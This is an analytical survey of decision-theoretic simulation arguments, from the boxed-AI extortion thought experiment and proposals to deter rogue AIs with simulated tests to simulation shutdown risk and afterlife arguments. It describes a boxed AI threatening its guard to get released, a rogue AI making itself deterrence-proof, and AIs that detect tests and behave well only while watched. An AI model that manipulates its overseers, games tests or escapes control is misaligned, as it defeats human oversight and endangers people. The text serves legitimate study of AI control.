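Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post "The AI in a box boxes you" (February 2010) describes an AI that can communicate with its guard, Dave, only through a text terminal. The AI asks Dave to let it out and says that if he refuses, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each of them for a thousand subjective years. It adds that the copies will start in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and relive his experiences since then, and that the torture will begin only if they also refuse. It then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

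Suppose there are *N* perfect copies of Dave, the AI keeps its word, and Dave thinks he is equally likely to be any of the *N* + 1 guards. He counts one death as 1 unit of harm and his own torture as 1,000 units. Releasing the real AI would kill eight billion people, and he cares about them even if he is a copy.

A Dave who follows causal decision theory asks what his own choice will cause. If he is a copy, refusing leads to his torture, and releasing the AI doesn't affect the outside world. If he is the original, refusing is harmless and releasing the AI is a catastrophe. The expected harm is therefore 1,000 × *N*/(*N* + 1) if he refuses and 8 billion/(*N* + 1) if he releases the AI. He should release it if there are more than eight million copies.

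An evidential Dave takes into account that perfect copies will choose as he does. If he releases the AI, he learns that the original has released it too, so he must count the full eight billion deaths. If he refuses, he learns that every copy is refusing and will suffer for it. His answer depends on whether he counts the other copies' suffering or just his own. With ten million copies, the costs are roughly these:

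| Dave's reasoning | Cost of refusing | Cost of releasing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1,000 | 800 | release |
| Evidential, ignoring the other copies' pain | 1,000 | 8 billion | refuse |
| Evidential, counting every copy's pain | 10 billion | 8 billion | release |

With only one million copies, he refuses in all three cases. Caring about the other copies makes no difference to the causal Dave, because he can't affect what they choose.

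A LessWrong commenter devised a version that separates causal and evidential decision theory in a different way. The AI will create simulated guards only if the real guard refuses to release it, and it will torture them whatever they answer. Suppose that Dave, the guard, cares only about himself. Causal reasoning gives him no reason to give in, since a simulated Dave will be tortured either way and the real Dave won't be tortured at all. But if he refuses, he can infer that the real guard refused, since he is either that guard or a simulation that exists only because that guard refused. He is then almost certainly a simulation awaiting torture. If he reasons evidentially, he therefore releases the AI, because doing so is better evidence that he is the real guard.

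Several readers objected that the AI could not learn enough through a text terminal to copy Dave. That is a good reply to a threat to reconstruct the dead, but a simulated guard has no original memories to compare with his own, so the AI could invent guards and give each a plausible past. However, their choices would be weaker evidence of what the real guard does, which would move the evidential answer to Armstrong's problem towards the causal one.

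Yudkowsky answered that he would always press the reset button, so any AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would see no point in making the threat. Wei Dai had pointed out that the AI might already have tortured the copies by the time Dave reached the button. Yudkowsky was relying on the AI to foresee his refusal, so his answer didn't depend on the button saving the copies. Like other policies of refusal, his policy works only against a threatener that adapts its behaviour to the person it is threatening.

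Another commenter proposed that the guard counter the threat with simulations of his own. The guard could resolve that if he ever helped create a friendly superintelligence, he would ask it to simulate his present situation many times and give a surprise party and a blissful life to every copy who refused. An AI in a box has limited computing power, so the rewarded copies could vastly outnumber the tortured ones. A guard who was unsure which he was would then have a selfish reason to refuse.

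### Nelson's deterrence proposal

Nelson had already suggested using simulations against hostile AIs in 2007, on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He imagined two possible futures. In one, people create a friendly AI in 2040. In the other, they accidentally create a rogue AI whose only goal is to carry out a calculation, *C*, to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which would incidentally kill everyone.

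Nelson proposed that people publicly promise now what they will do if the friendly AI arrives. In about 2050, they will ask it to recreate the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals, beliefs and observations, and let the copy run until it thinks it is about to decide humanity's fate. If the copy tries to destroy humanity, they will switch it off before it can finish the calculation *C*. If it makes itself friendly and finds a harmless way to do the calculation, they will let it finish. A real rogue AI in 2040 will have read about the promise on the internet. It cannot tell whether it is in 2040 or is a copy being tested in 2050, so it may decide to behave.

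He also promised, more generally, that people would ask the friendly AI which promise made in 2007 would have been most likely to deter a rogue AI, and then act as though they had made that one. Years later, a LessWrong commenter who thought an AI might read the discussion pledged to carry out both proposals.

This is a basilisk-style argument with the roles reversed. The AI hears the argument, and the later agents are people who have a friendly AI. Unlike Roko's argument, it can work on an AI that follows causal decision theory, because if the AI is in a test, its good behaviour causes it to be allowed to finish *C*. But the people can keep their promise only in a future where no rogue AI has taken over, and by then they gain nothing by keeping it. Michael Vassar, in a comment under Nelson's *Things that could go wrong* (2007), suggested that people might be unable to bind themselves to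 keeping it.

Nelson called the idea a possible last line of defence, with a small but not negligible chance of success. He listed ways an AI might be "deterrence-proof". It might destroy the world before considering that it could be in a simulation, or its programmers might have given it an axiom that its world was real. An AI that reasoned evidentially might also choose to run many simulations of itself. If it meant to treat those copies well, its decision to run them would be evidence that it was one of them rather than a subject in a human test.

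### From a threat to a bargain

Nelson's readers soon reinterpreted his proposal as a bargain between AIs. In this version, the rogue AI leaves humanity alone in the future it controls, and the friendly AI carries out *C* in the future it controls. Each gives up little by doing what the other wants. Neither needs to have made its promise first, and the friendly AI could work out the terms even if nobody had posted anything in 2007.

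One commenter observed that the rogue AI could make such a trade without being confused about whether it is simulated. It only needs to believe that the other side will keep its part of the bargain, and to care about what happens in a future other than its own. That makes the bargain a form of acausal trade. The commenter also worried that the friendly AI might use up all its resources satisfying every AI that could have arisen in a disaster.

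### When an AI would ignore the threat

To avoid being deterred, a rogue AI might rewrite itself before it looked at the outside world, so that it could not understand such threats. People who later simulated it would find that it had already done this, so the AI would have moved first.

A LessWrong commenter worked out when this would pay. Let *Pb* be the AI's chance of completing its calculation if it takes over the Earth, *Pg* its chance if it holds back, and *Pn* its credence that it is not in a simulation. An AI that ignores the threat succeeds with probability *Pb* if it is real, and fails if it is simulated, because its testers switch it off. Its overall chance is *Pb* × *Pn*. An AI that heeds the threat has a chance of *Pg* either way. Ignoring the threat is therefore better only if

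*Pb* × *Pn* > *Pg*.

If *Pb* is 0.9 and *Pg* is 0.6, the AI should ignore the threat when *Pn* is above 2/3.

| *Pn* | Chance of success if it ignores the threat | Chance if it heeds the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3/4 | 0.675 | 0.60 |
| 2/3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

A few simulations might be enough to bring *Pn* below 2/3. Suppose there is one chance in ten of a friendly AI and nine in ten of a rogue one. If people with a friendly AI would run *n* tests, the AI should expect *n* simulated rogues for every nine real ones, so *Pn* is 9/(9 + *n*). Four tests give 69% and five give 64%, so five would be enough. If the chance of a friendly AI were one in a million, it would take about half a million tests.

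The calculation assumes that the testers switch off an AI that can't understand the threat. If they spared such AIs because nobody can deter them, every rogue AI would have a reason to become one. So the testers would have to commit to punishing AIs that the threat had already failed to deter, and each side would again be trying to hold firm until the other gave in. The commenter concluded that people should not build an AI that rejects the simulation argument, since nothing it sees inside a perfect simulation could change its mind.

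### Other objections to testing AIs

Some goals give an AI no reason to cooperate in a simulation. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible may not count simulated ones. It can then reason that if it is real it should take over, and if it is simulated nothing it does will matter. Nelson's example avoids this problem because a calculation done inside a simulation is still a real calculation, and the AI wants only a finite amount of it. The testers could also reward the paperclip-maximizing AI with real paperclips, outside the simulation.

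The number of possible AIs is another difficulty. One critic pointed out that a rogue AI's goal might involve digits of pi, huge prime numbers or any of countless obscure constants, and that people could never simulate them all. A defender answered that a random sample would do, provided that it roughly matched the AIs that might have arisen. This works if the proportions are right. If there are a million equally likely goals, each accounts for a millionth of the real rogues and a millionth of the tests, so *Pn* stays the same. But the testers may get the proportions wrong. If they think a goal is a hundred times rarer than it is, deterring an AI with that goal will take more than 450 tests, where five would otherwise have been enough.

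According to *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, a conservative estimate is that a computer could simulate all of human history a million times every second, but a superintelligent AI might take much more computing power to simulate than human beings. The writer Gwern suggested to Nelson that a rogue AI could deliberately use more computing power to see whether its universe ran out of it. Defenders of the proposal reply that a simulation need not be as detailed as reality, because its inhabitants have never seen reality and don't know how much detail to expect. The testers could even edit the AI's memory whenever it noticed something wrong. That would take more than a straightforward simulation of physics, since the testers would have to keep track of what the AI was thinking even as it rewrote its own mind.

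A LessWrong commenter compared the problem to a car emissions scandal in which manufacturers installed engine software that recognised a test and reduced pollution only during it. An AI that could tell a test from reality would behave well in the test and pursue its own goals afterwards.

### Anthropic capture

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a related way of controlling a powerful AI, which he called *anthropic capture*. The AI thinks it might be in a simulation, so it tries to behave in ways that its simulators will reward. It might do this even if nobody had promised to simulate it. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, compares the belief to an off-switch that the AI cannot stop anyone from pressing. Developers might encourage this belief by telling the AI, truthfully, that they had simulated its predecessors before building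 them. The belief might fade if the AI saw no sign of a simulator for a long time.

Whether an AI is restrained by the belief that it may be in a simulation depends on how much it wants. Casper, following Bostrom, contrasts goals that an AI can more or less fully satisfy with goals that it cannot. Suppose an AI is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation. If it behaves, it gets 100 units of what it wants, whether or not it is simulated. If it tries to take over, it gets a million units in reality and nothing in a simulation. An AI that always wants more will try to take over, since this is worth 1,000 units on average. An AI that would be satisfied with 100 units will behave, because taking over would give it only one chance in a thousand of getting them.

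### Soares's doubts

In the 2022 post *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares argued that people should not expect logical decision theories to make AIs treat them well. An agent that follows such a theory cooperates only when cooperating gets it more of what it wants. Suppose people release an AI because it looks likely to give them half of the reachable universe. If they would have released an equally convincing traitor, the AI can betray them and get twice as many paperclips. This is the bluffing objection with humanity in the position of Roko's readers. Soares thinks that anyone who understood an AI well enough to tell an honest one from a traitor could probably build a friendly AI and would not need to bargain.

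Soares also rejected several plans that use simulations. In one, the AI gives humanity half the universe, and people use some of that half to run tests and reward AIs that behaved. If the reward is 1% of the universe, a cooperative AI ends up with 51%, when it could have kept everything. If people instead threaten to make simulated AIs miserable, he expects a logical agent to refuse, since giving in would invite more threats. To influence such an agent, people would have to carry out the threat even though they knew it didn't work.

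*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates some of these doubts. Present-day AIs can already tell in many circumstances that they are being tested. A superintelligent AI would have better evidence that its world was real, since reality contains far more computing power than the AI itself needs and a convincing account of how the AI came to exist. If it made a brilliant trade on the stock market, developers would find it very hard to fake the billion human-level trades that would follow in response. The AI might still wonder about simulators beyond the known universe, but it would then face the many gods objection. It would have no particular reason to think that the simulators wanted it to be kind to humans, since an alien might just as well want it to kill them.

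### Paying the AI instead

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) tries to answer Soares with a better offer. If humanity creates a friendly superintelligence and spreads through the universe, its descendants would simulate many societies on the verge of building AI. Each time a hostile AI took over a simulated society, they would check whether it left the humans on Earth alone and bound itself never to harm them. It would have to do both before it could work out whether it was in a simulation. An AI that passed would get ten real planets, while one that failed would get at most a server to run on.

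This proposal differs from most of the plans Soares attacked. The simulators are a civilisation spanning many galaxies, not a present-day company, and they offer resources from worlds where humanity succeeded, not territory the AI has given up. They also ask for one planet, not half the universe. An AI that wants planets should accept if its credence that it is in such a simulation is above 1/11, since a 1/11 chance of gaining ten planets balances a 10/11 chance of losing one. Matolcsi denies that the proposal is a threat, because most AIs would be glad that the simulations existed. The reputation test for distinguishing extortion from trade supports him, because an AI known to accept such offers would do better than one known to refuse them.

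He answers the objection about rival simulators by arguing that humanity's descendants have at least as much reason as anyone to simulate Earth at this point in its history. He wrote the post mainly so that a future AI would find it and have evidence that people really would make the offer. *Message to Any Future AI*, by Alexey Turchin, also addresses AIs directly and uses what it calls "Rolf Nelson's attack" to argue that simulators are testing them for benevolence. A published promise is better evidence than the mere possibility of a simulator, but it is still weak evidence about what a civilisation millions of years from now will do.

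Soares replied that humanity's chance of success might be so low that the survivors wouldn't have enough to offer. If *s* is the chance that a civilisation like ours succeeds, each success has to make up for (1 − *s*)/*s* failures, so the survivors must offer more than that many planets in total, however they divide them among the simulations. If the chance is one in ten, they need slightly more than nine planets. If it is one in a million, they need about a million, which is trivial for a civilisation with many galaxies. But Soares suggested that success might be as unlikely as 75 coin tosses all landing heads, in which case they would need about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> planets. Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better than that. He adds that the relevant chance is that of any civilisation roughly like ours, not just of those that have already reached our present position.

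A more difficult problem is that the AI could lose more than one planet by sparing humanity. It might have to avoid turning the Earth into a factory, which would delay its expansion into space. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year's delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If aliens are expanding too, he thinks the yearly loss could be as much as one part in a hundred million. At that rate, the survivors would have to give away about a ten-millionth of what they own to compensate for a one-year delay if success has one chance in ten, or about 1% if it has one chance in a million.

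Some people would refuse on principle, because the survivors give up more planets than the proposal saves. Matolcsi accepts that the deal is bad for anyone who only wants to maximize total happiness, but says he would still give up the planets because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. Even an AI that accepted the offer might kill many people first. He would reduce the number of planets it receives in proportion to the deaths, but a few planets matter little to an AI that could improve its chances of winning the whole universe by starting a nuclear war.

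## Ideas meant to change which simulations later generations run

Roko's threat and Matolcsi's offer both depend on someone punishing or rewarding an agent for what it did. An idea about simulation might matter even without a threat or an offer. People might end their own world by discovering that it is a simulation, or gain a reason to expect an afterlife by planning to provide one for others.

### Shutting down a simulation whose inhabitants know

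In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) considered how people should act if they might be living in one. He imagined a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, run for one visitor from the future. If the visitor gets bored or wanders into the street, the computer may erase the other guests. Guests who suspect this and want to survive should keep him entertained and indoors. Hanson drew more general advice from such cases, including that people should care less about others. He also remarked that simulators might tend to end a simulation once enough people in it were confident they were simulated. Anyone who wants a long life would then have a reason to stop that confidence from spreading.

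This basilisk-style argument does not depend on an unusual decision theory. The simulators live later than the period they simulate, and they can see what its inhabitants believe. If they react to a belief by switching off the computer, the people who spread that belief will have helped cause the death of everyone in the simulation, including those who never heard the idea.

Hanson qualified the point by adding that the simulators' real ancestors presumably included many people who said they were probably living in a simulation, so a similar number in a simulated world should do no harm, and too few might even be a problem. If one person in fifty believed this in the original history, a simulation would differ from that history if half the population believed it or if nobody did. Someone inside the simulation can't look up the original figure, so she doesn't know whether her world has too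 many believers or too few.

### Experiments that might reveal a simulation

The philosopher Preston Greene is more worried about experiments than about beliefs. In 2012, physicists at the University of Washington proposed looking for signs of a simulation in high-energy cosmic rays. A computer with finite resources would have to divide space and time into small units, and this might leave a trace in the rays' spectrum. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene argues that such a search could be dangerous. His premises are roughly these:

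1. We may be living in an ancestor simulation.
2. If we are, its purpose is at least as likely to be research as entertainment. Finding out what caused the First World War would take a vast number of simulations with different starting conditions, while one might be enough for entertainment.
3. Proof that the world is a simulation could never turn up in an unsimulated history. If it changed the course of events, it would spoil the simulators' data.
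4. Programmers today usually stop a program that has gone wrong and restart it. Repairing a simulation while it runs, by altering its physics or its inhabitants' minds, might spoil the data too.
5. The end of our world would be many times worse than the discovery would be good.

Philosophers in an unsimulated world could write the same papers about simulation as philosophers here, so theorising doesn't make a simulated history diverge from a real one. If Greene is right, telling people about the simulation argument is much safer than testing it.

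He compares testing whether we are in a simulation to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. The "boring" result, in which nothing happens, is only weak evidence that the gun is empty. Likewise, no experiment could show that we are not in a simulation, because a simulation could produce any observation. Nearly all of an experiment's value must therefore come from the "shocking" result, which is also the result that might kill everybody.

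It is tempting to reply that the experiment is safe because it will almost certainly find nothing. Let *p* be the chance that it reveals a simulation, *t* the chance that the simulators then shut it down, *K* the value of the knowledge, *L* the loss if the world ends, and *b* the value of finding nothing. The experiment is worth

(1 − *p*) × *b* + *p* × (*K* − *t* × *L*).

If *b* is zero, a small *p* shrinks the benefit and the danger by the same proportion, so it cannot make a bad experiment good. If *K* is 1 and *L* is 1,000,000, the experiment is a mistake whenever *t* is above one in a million.

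But *b* may not be zero, because measurements of cosmic rays are useful to physicists even if they reveal nothing about simulators. If *b* is 0.001 and *t* is one in a hundred, the experiment is worth doing as long as *p* is below about one in ten million. Greene's argument is therefore strongest against an experiment that has no other purpose and is proposed by people who think it has a real chance of succeeding.

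Critics have attacked most of the premises. Learning that they lived in a simulation might have little effect on the events the simulators were studying, because people would still have wars, pandemics and a changing climate to deal with, and billions already believe that somebody created the world. A faulty experiment could also convince people in an unsimulated world that they were in a simulation. Data from a world that had made the discovery would still be useful to simulators who wanted to know what would happen next. Greene himself makes an exception for simulations designed to study such a discovery.

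Greene denies that he is repeating Pascal's wager, because the loss is finite and his argument depends on how likely it is. He must therefore also consider rival threats. Simulators who suspect that they are in a simulation themselves might be especially interested in societies that discover they are simulated, and might shut down those that seem unlikely to discover it. If this is as probable as the danger Greene describes, caution is a reason both to do the experiment and not to do it.

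The *New York Times* brought the warning to a wide audience in 2019. Scott Alexander replied in a blog post, *Don't Fear The Simulators* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), that there was probably nothing to worry about. He observed that the simulators could notice the discovery only if something was monitoring the simulation, though he thought people should expect such monitoring. A monitor that could recognise a successful experiment might also be able to falsify the reading before anyone saw it. Falsifying one reading would disturb the simulated history much less than rewriting its physics, so the simulators might prefer it to starting again.

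### Reasons not to create simulations

Fear of a shutdown could also change what our descendants do. A computer that runs an ancestor simulation must also do the computing for any simulations that its inhabitants run. If an unsimulated civilisation runs 1,000 simulations and each of those runs 1,000 more, its computer must support a million extra worlds, and another round would add a billion. Greene thinks the simplest solution would be to shut down any simulation whose inhabitants try to start their own. People about to start their first ancestor simulation would have more reason than ever to think they were simulated themselves, and starting it would risk a shutdown.

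In his example, a computer scientist called Margaret has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her past life. It ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program. For her, running it is worth 1 if she is the original and −1 if she is a simulation, and not running it is worth 0. If *s* is the probability that she is a simulation, running the program is worth

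(1 − *s*) − *s* = 1 − 2*s*.

If Margaret follows causal decision theory, she should run the program if *s* is below one half. But the simulated Margarets exist only if the original ran the program, and the original has the same reasons as she does. The more certain she becomes that she will run it, the more certain she should be that doing so will kill her. If this makes her lean towards refusing, she has less reason to think she is a simulation, and running the program looks safe again. Some causal decision theorists accept that she has no stable answer. If she follows evidential decision theory, she refuses, because running the program would be strong evidence that she is one of the millions of simulated Margarets.

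If Margaret expects to refuse for reasons that the original would share, she can conclude that she *is* the original. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* applies similar reasoning to whole civilisations. Any civilisation that doesn't know whether it is in a simulation has a selfish reason not to create conscious simulated beings, even if it seems to have plenty of computing power. Those beings might create simulations of their own, and so on until a computer that the civilisation itself runs on failed, or its owners might shut everything down first. On this view, advanced civilisations will rarely run ancestor simulations, so we are probably not in one.

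The warning is thus a self-defeating prophecy. If every civilisation heeds it, nobody lives in a simulation, and nobody was ever in danger.

### The afterlife argument

A writer on LessWrong used the same connection between what people decide and what they should believe to argue for hope. The writer thought the idea interesting but unlikely to be true. It has six steps:

1. If our descendants will run many ancestor simulations, we are probably in one ourselves, as Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, had argued. Evidence about what civilisations like ours will do is therefore evidence about where we are.
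2. A simulation could give its inhabitants a long and happy afterlife, reunited with people who had died before them.
3. Many people would like such an afterlife.
4. Some people act to match an outcome that is already settled. One-boxers do this in Newcomb's problem, and so do Calvinists who live devoutly although they believe that God has already chosen whom to save.
5. Such people might resolve to create simulations with afterlives, in the hope that someone has done the same for them.
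6. Anyone who makes this resolution should become more confident of having an afterlife.

These simulations would contain new people instead of copies of the dead, so the argument doesn't depend on whether Ruth has reason to care about a copy of herself. It only requires that the inhabitants can't tell their lives from ours.

If a share *f* of civilisations at our stage goes on to run such simulations, and each of those civilisations simulates nine populations as large as its own, Bostrom's formula puts the chance of being in a simulation at 9*f*/(9*f* + 1).

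| *f* | Chance of being in a simulation |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 1 | 90% |

This is also the chance of an afterlife if every simulation has one. If the same civilisations each ran 90 more populations for research and switched them off at the end, the chance of an afterlife with *f* at 0.5 would fall from 82% to 9%, even though the chance of being in a simulation would rise to 98%.

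### Whether one's own resolve is evidence

The sixth step depends on how strong a resolution is as evidence about *f*. Suppose Nadia thinks *f* is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.5. Her chance of an afterlife is then 45%, the average of 8% if *f* is 0.01 and 82% if it is 0.5. If her whole civilisation ran the simulations, she would have strong evidence for the higher figure, because a civilisation is fifty times as likely to run them if *f* is 0.5. One person's resolution is much weaker evidence. If 2% of those who hear the idea resolve to act on it when *f* is 0.5, and 1% when *f* is 0.01, a resolution is only twice as likely under the higher figure.

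| What Nadia learns | Chance that *f* is 0.5 | Chance of an afterlife |
|---|---|---|
| nothing new | 50% | 45% |
| she has not made the resolution | 50% | 45% |
| she has made the resolution | 67% | 57% |
| her civilisation runs the simulations | 98% | 80% |

Even the rise to 57% may be too large. Nadia already knows how badly she wants an afterlife and how she thinks about Newcomb's problem. If these are what lead people to make the resolution, she had the evidence before she decided, so her decision gives her no new evidence.

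A causal decision theorist can accept every figure in the table and still see no reason to make the resolution, because nothing Nadia does can change whether she is in a simulation. Whatever she gives up for it is lost, like the thousand dollars that a one-boxer leaves behind. An evidential decision theorist compares 57% with 45%, and makes the resolution if it means giving up less than about 12% of what the afterlife is worth. Logical decision theories support the resolution only if the people who decide about simulations elsewhere use the same decision procedure as she does, and a loose statistical link doesn't show that.

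If Nadia heard that thousands of other people had made the resolution, she would raise her estimate whichever theory she held. The theories differ on whether she should make the resolution herself in order to receive good news.

In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) applies the same reasoning to the survival of humanity. In what he calls salvation simulations, people like us are safe from catastrophe although their evidence suggests otherwise. In doom simulations, catastrophe happens whatever they do. Evidential decision theory favours setting up a fund for salvation simulations, because doing so would be evidence that our own prospects are better. Under causal decision theory, the fund has no such benefit, and the money would be better spent on something else.

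In a report for the Sentience Institute, Saad also notes a limit to the evidential case. Suppose a nuclear war is likely within 50 years, and nobody will be able to run salvation simulations for a century. Anyone who runs them will already have escaped the war, so the fund can do little to lower the probability of war now. The reasoning also makes some research look harmful, because if researchers studied the risks by simulating thousands of civilisations that die young, that would be evidence that ours will die young too.

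Someone who doubts evidential decision theory might still act on it as a hedge. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist who is unsure which theory is right should follow the evidential one when much more is at stake according to it, even if she thinks the causal one is much more likely to be true. If Nadia gave evidential decision theory one chance in ten, she could apply this reasoning to her own afterlife and make a sacrifice worth up to about 1.2% of its value. A genuine altruist could want such simulations simply because they would be good for the people in them, a reason that a causal theorist can also accept.

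A LessWrong reader objected that if simulations with afterlives were common, he should expect to find himself in heaven already. Suppose each 80-year simulated life leads to an 8,000-year afterlife. If *f* is 0.5, ordinary lives make up only about 1% of all years lived, compared with 11% if *f* is 0.01. Nadia's being in an ordinary life would then be evidence for the lower value of *f*, and would reduce her initial 45% to about 16%. This objection treats the present as a random sample of all years lived, which is disputed.

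### What spreading each idea would do

Roko's argument supposedly endangers only those who hear it. But shutting down a simulation would kill everyone in it, and if simulations with afterlives exist, their inhabitants will enjoy those afterlives whether or not they heard the argument for them. Spreading ideas about shutdowns or afterlives can help or harm people who never hear them, mainly by influencing later generations who read about simulations and decide whether to run them.

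Under these two ideas, later generations who fear a shutdown should create no conscious simulations, while those who hope for an afterlife should create as many good ones as they can. If Greene is right, the hopeful would risk their own world by switching on their simulations. They could answer that simulators who provide an afterlife would move them into it. Greene considers whether people might wake in paradise after a shutdown, but thinks that for now the idea resembles speculative theology.

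Spreading the hope could also backfire. If it made people more eager to build simulations but not to provide the afterlives, it would lead to many more short lives with nothing after them. By the evidential reasoning that made the idea attractive, those who spread it would then have more reason to think their own lives are like that.

Whether later people would keep a resolution depends on what they would gain by keeping it once the technology existed. The evidential Bob has no reason to punish Alice, because he has already seen whether she paid. Descendants who inherited a promise to create afterlives, however, would still not know whether they were in a simulation, so keeping the promise would still be good news for them. Descendants who reason causally would keep it only out of kindness or respect for the dead, much as Nelson's plan to test rogue AIs relies on people keeping an expensive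 promise after the danger has passed. If nine civilisations in ten broke the promise, an *f* of 0.5 would fall to 0.05, and the chance of an afterlife would fall from 82% to 31%.

A resolution never to run simulations seems easier to keep than one to limit climate change, because breaking it might be fatal. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* contrasts this with climate change, where each country gains by letting others make the sacrifices. A civilisation that fears being shut down has a reason not to run simulations, whatever others do.

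Dainton (2002), in *Innocence Lost*, is much more doubtful. He considers a ban with a different purpose, to let later generations feel surer that their own lives are real. A ban would be unpopular because the public and powerful companies would want ever more lifelike simulations for entertainment. Most people would not take the argument seriously until they had tried the technology, and by then billions of simulations would exist. A ban would also have to last indefinitely, and nobody could be sure later generations would keep it.

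Dainton's last point implies that a ban is much more fragile than a promise. If a ban had a 1% chance of failing each century, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, and one lapse could produce more simulated people than had ever lived. A later generation could still keep a promise to create simulations with afterlives, even if the hundred generations before it had broken that promise.

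## How such ideas can weaken moral concern

An idea about simulations or vengeful AIs can do harm even if no later agent ever punishes anyone, because readers who take it seriously, such as politicians, programmers or AIs, may treat other people worse or do less for them. They might reason that other people may not be real, that the far future may never arrive, that caring could bring punishment, or that ignoring the pain of simulated people is the best defence against threats to torture them.

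*Moral concern* is the weight an agent gives to others' interests in its decisions. An agent can help others less without giving their interests less weight, because it has changed its mind about who exists or what would be lost by helping. For example, someone who leaves a figure in a burning building because she correctly believes it is a shop dummy has not become callous.

### People who may not be real

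Hanson advised people who might be living in a simulation to care less about others, all else being equal. He based this advice on what simulations are probably like, not on new values. By what people "should" do, he meant whatever satisfies ordinary human preferences, which include wanting other people to live long and avoid pain.

One premise is that simulating detail takes a lot of computing power. Engineers who simulate a vibrating aircraft wing use finer detail where the wing bends most. In Hanson's simulated party, most of the computing power would likewise go to the people near the visitor. Those further away might behave at random, following statistics from earlier simulations, or replay the records of earlier simulated people. Some faces in a crowd might be very simple programs that only move and mumble. A guest at the party might also feel less urge to help the poor in Ethiopia,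 because Ethiopia is not part of her simulation.

Hanson's other premise is that few simulations last through all of human history, so a simulated world is more likely to end soon. This gives people a reason to live for today, but it weakens the case for saving for their own retirement as much as the case for protecting later generations. If every simulation faithfully reproduced all of history, neither premise would hold, and only people who wanted to influence "real" history, or to have real people think well of them, would have reason to act differently.

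In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, Schwitzgebel (2024) argues that if we live in a simulation, we should take seriously the possibility that it is small or brief. He was answering the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested that life in a simulation would not be too bad. Chalmers notes that his own arguments require only humanlike simulations, which need not reproduce every detail of a brain. If so, a simulator could save a great deal of computing power without filling the world with dummies.

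Even someone who accepts Hanson's premises has little reason to stop helping. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that she is in a simulation, and that half the distant people in it would be dummies. A stranger abroad then has a 10% chance of being a dummy, so a gift that would do a real person 100 units of good has an expected value of 90 units. If her money does a hundred times as much good abroad as at home, the chance that a stranger abroad is a dummy would have to exceed 99% before she should keep it at home. Schwitzgebel's *1% Skepticism* (2015) defends giving about a 1% probability to radically sceptical possibilities, including simulation. At that level, the gift would lose at most one unit of expected value.

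The discount would be much larger if she were probably the only conscious person in her world. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, observes that a simulator could run about seven billion single-mind simulations for every one that contained the whole human population. But few simulators would be interested enough in one particular person to do this, and many more might want to simulate a wide range of people, including her. Convincing friends are also hard to fake without simulating them, and their stories are more believable if their own colleagues are simulated too, so it might be easiest to simulate everybody. Tomasik concludes that such simulations could justify giving slightly more weight to people one can observe directly.

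Some of Hanson's advice favours kindness, because descendants might enjoy playing God and might reward simulated people who had led praiseworthy lives. But descendants might also prefer entertaining simulations, so he suggests being dramatic, and his examples of dramatic qualities include both "heroic" and "violent". Even martyrdom might be worthwhile if the story was good enough that other descendants simulated the martyr again. Reasoning that can support either heroism or violence is a poor guide to conduct, but someone who wanted an excuse to be selfish could still choose the parts that suited them.

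### A future that may never arrive

Many altruists focus on the far future because it could contain vastly more people than the present. Tomasik, who prioritizes reducing suffering, calls the extreme form of this view "far-future fanaticism" and uses Hanson's premise about short simulations to argue against it.

Let *E* be the amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or two, and *N* the average amount that civilisations like ours go on to create with their computers. Helping present beings has a value proportional to *E*. It does some good even in a simulation, provided that the simulation includes those beings and runs for a few decades. Work on the far future matters only if we are not in a simulation, because simulating a civilisation that fills galaxies would be extremely expensive. Its value is therefore proportional to

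*P* × *N* × *T* × *D*,

where *P* is the probability that we are not in a simulation. *T* measures how much more intense the experiences of future digital minds will be, and how much more control people will have over them. *D* is a discount for the difficulty of reliably influencing anything so remote.

If *P* were close to one, the far future would matter incomparably more, since *N* might be 10<sup>30</sup> times as large as *E*. But a larger future also has room for more simulations of the past. Let *F* be the share of all that future experience which occurs in simulations of planets at our stage. Tomasik assumes that simulators simulate each kind of civilisation about as often as it really occurs. There are then *N* × *F* units of simulated experience for every *E* units of the original kind, so *P* is *E*/(*E* + *N* × *F*). Dividing the value of far-future work by the value of present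 help gives

*T* × *D*/(*F* + *E*/*N*),

which is very close to *T* × *D*/*F* when *E*/*N* is tiny. The size of the future has almost disappeared from the answer.

Tomasik sets *T* at 10,000, in case a small part of the future contains extraordinarily intense experiences. He sets *D* at one in a thousand, because people often cannot tell whether their efforts will make the far future better or worse, and later generations may undo them. His *F* is one in a million. With these guesses, far-future work is still ten million times as valuable as present help:

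| *F* | Value of far-future work divided by value of present help |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>31</sup> |
| 10<sup>−20</sup> | 10<sup>21</sup> |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>7</sup> |
| 10<sup>−2</sup> | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 |

The possibility of simulations enormously reduces the advantage of far-future work but doesn't reverse it. With his values of *T* and *D*, far-future work would still be more valuable even if our descendants used all their computers to simulate planets like ours. Helping people now is more valuable only if *T* × *D* is smaller than *F*. For example, if future experiences were no more intense than ours, and influencing them were ten million times harder than helping people now, helping people now would be ten times as valuable as far-future work.

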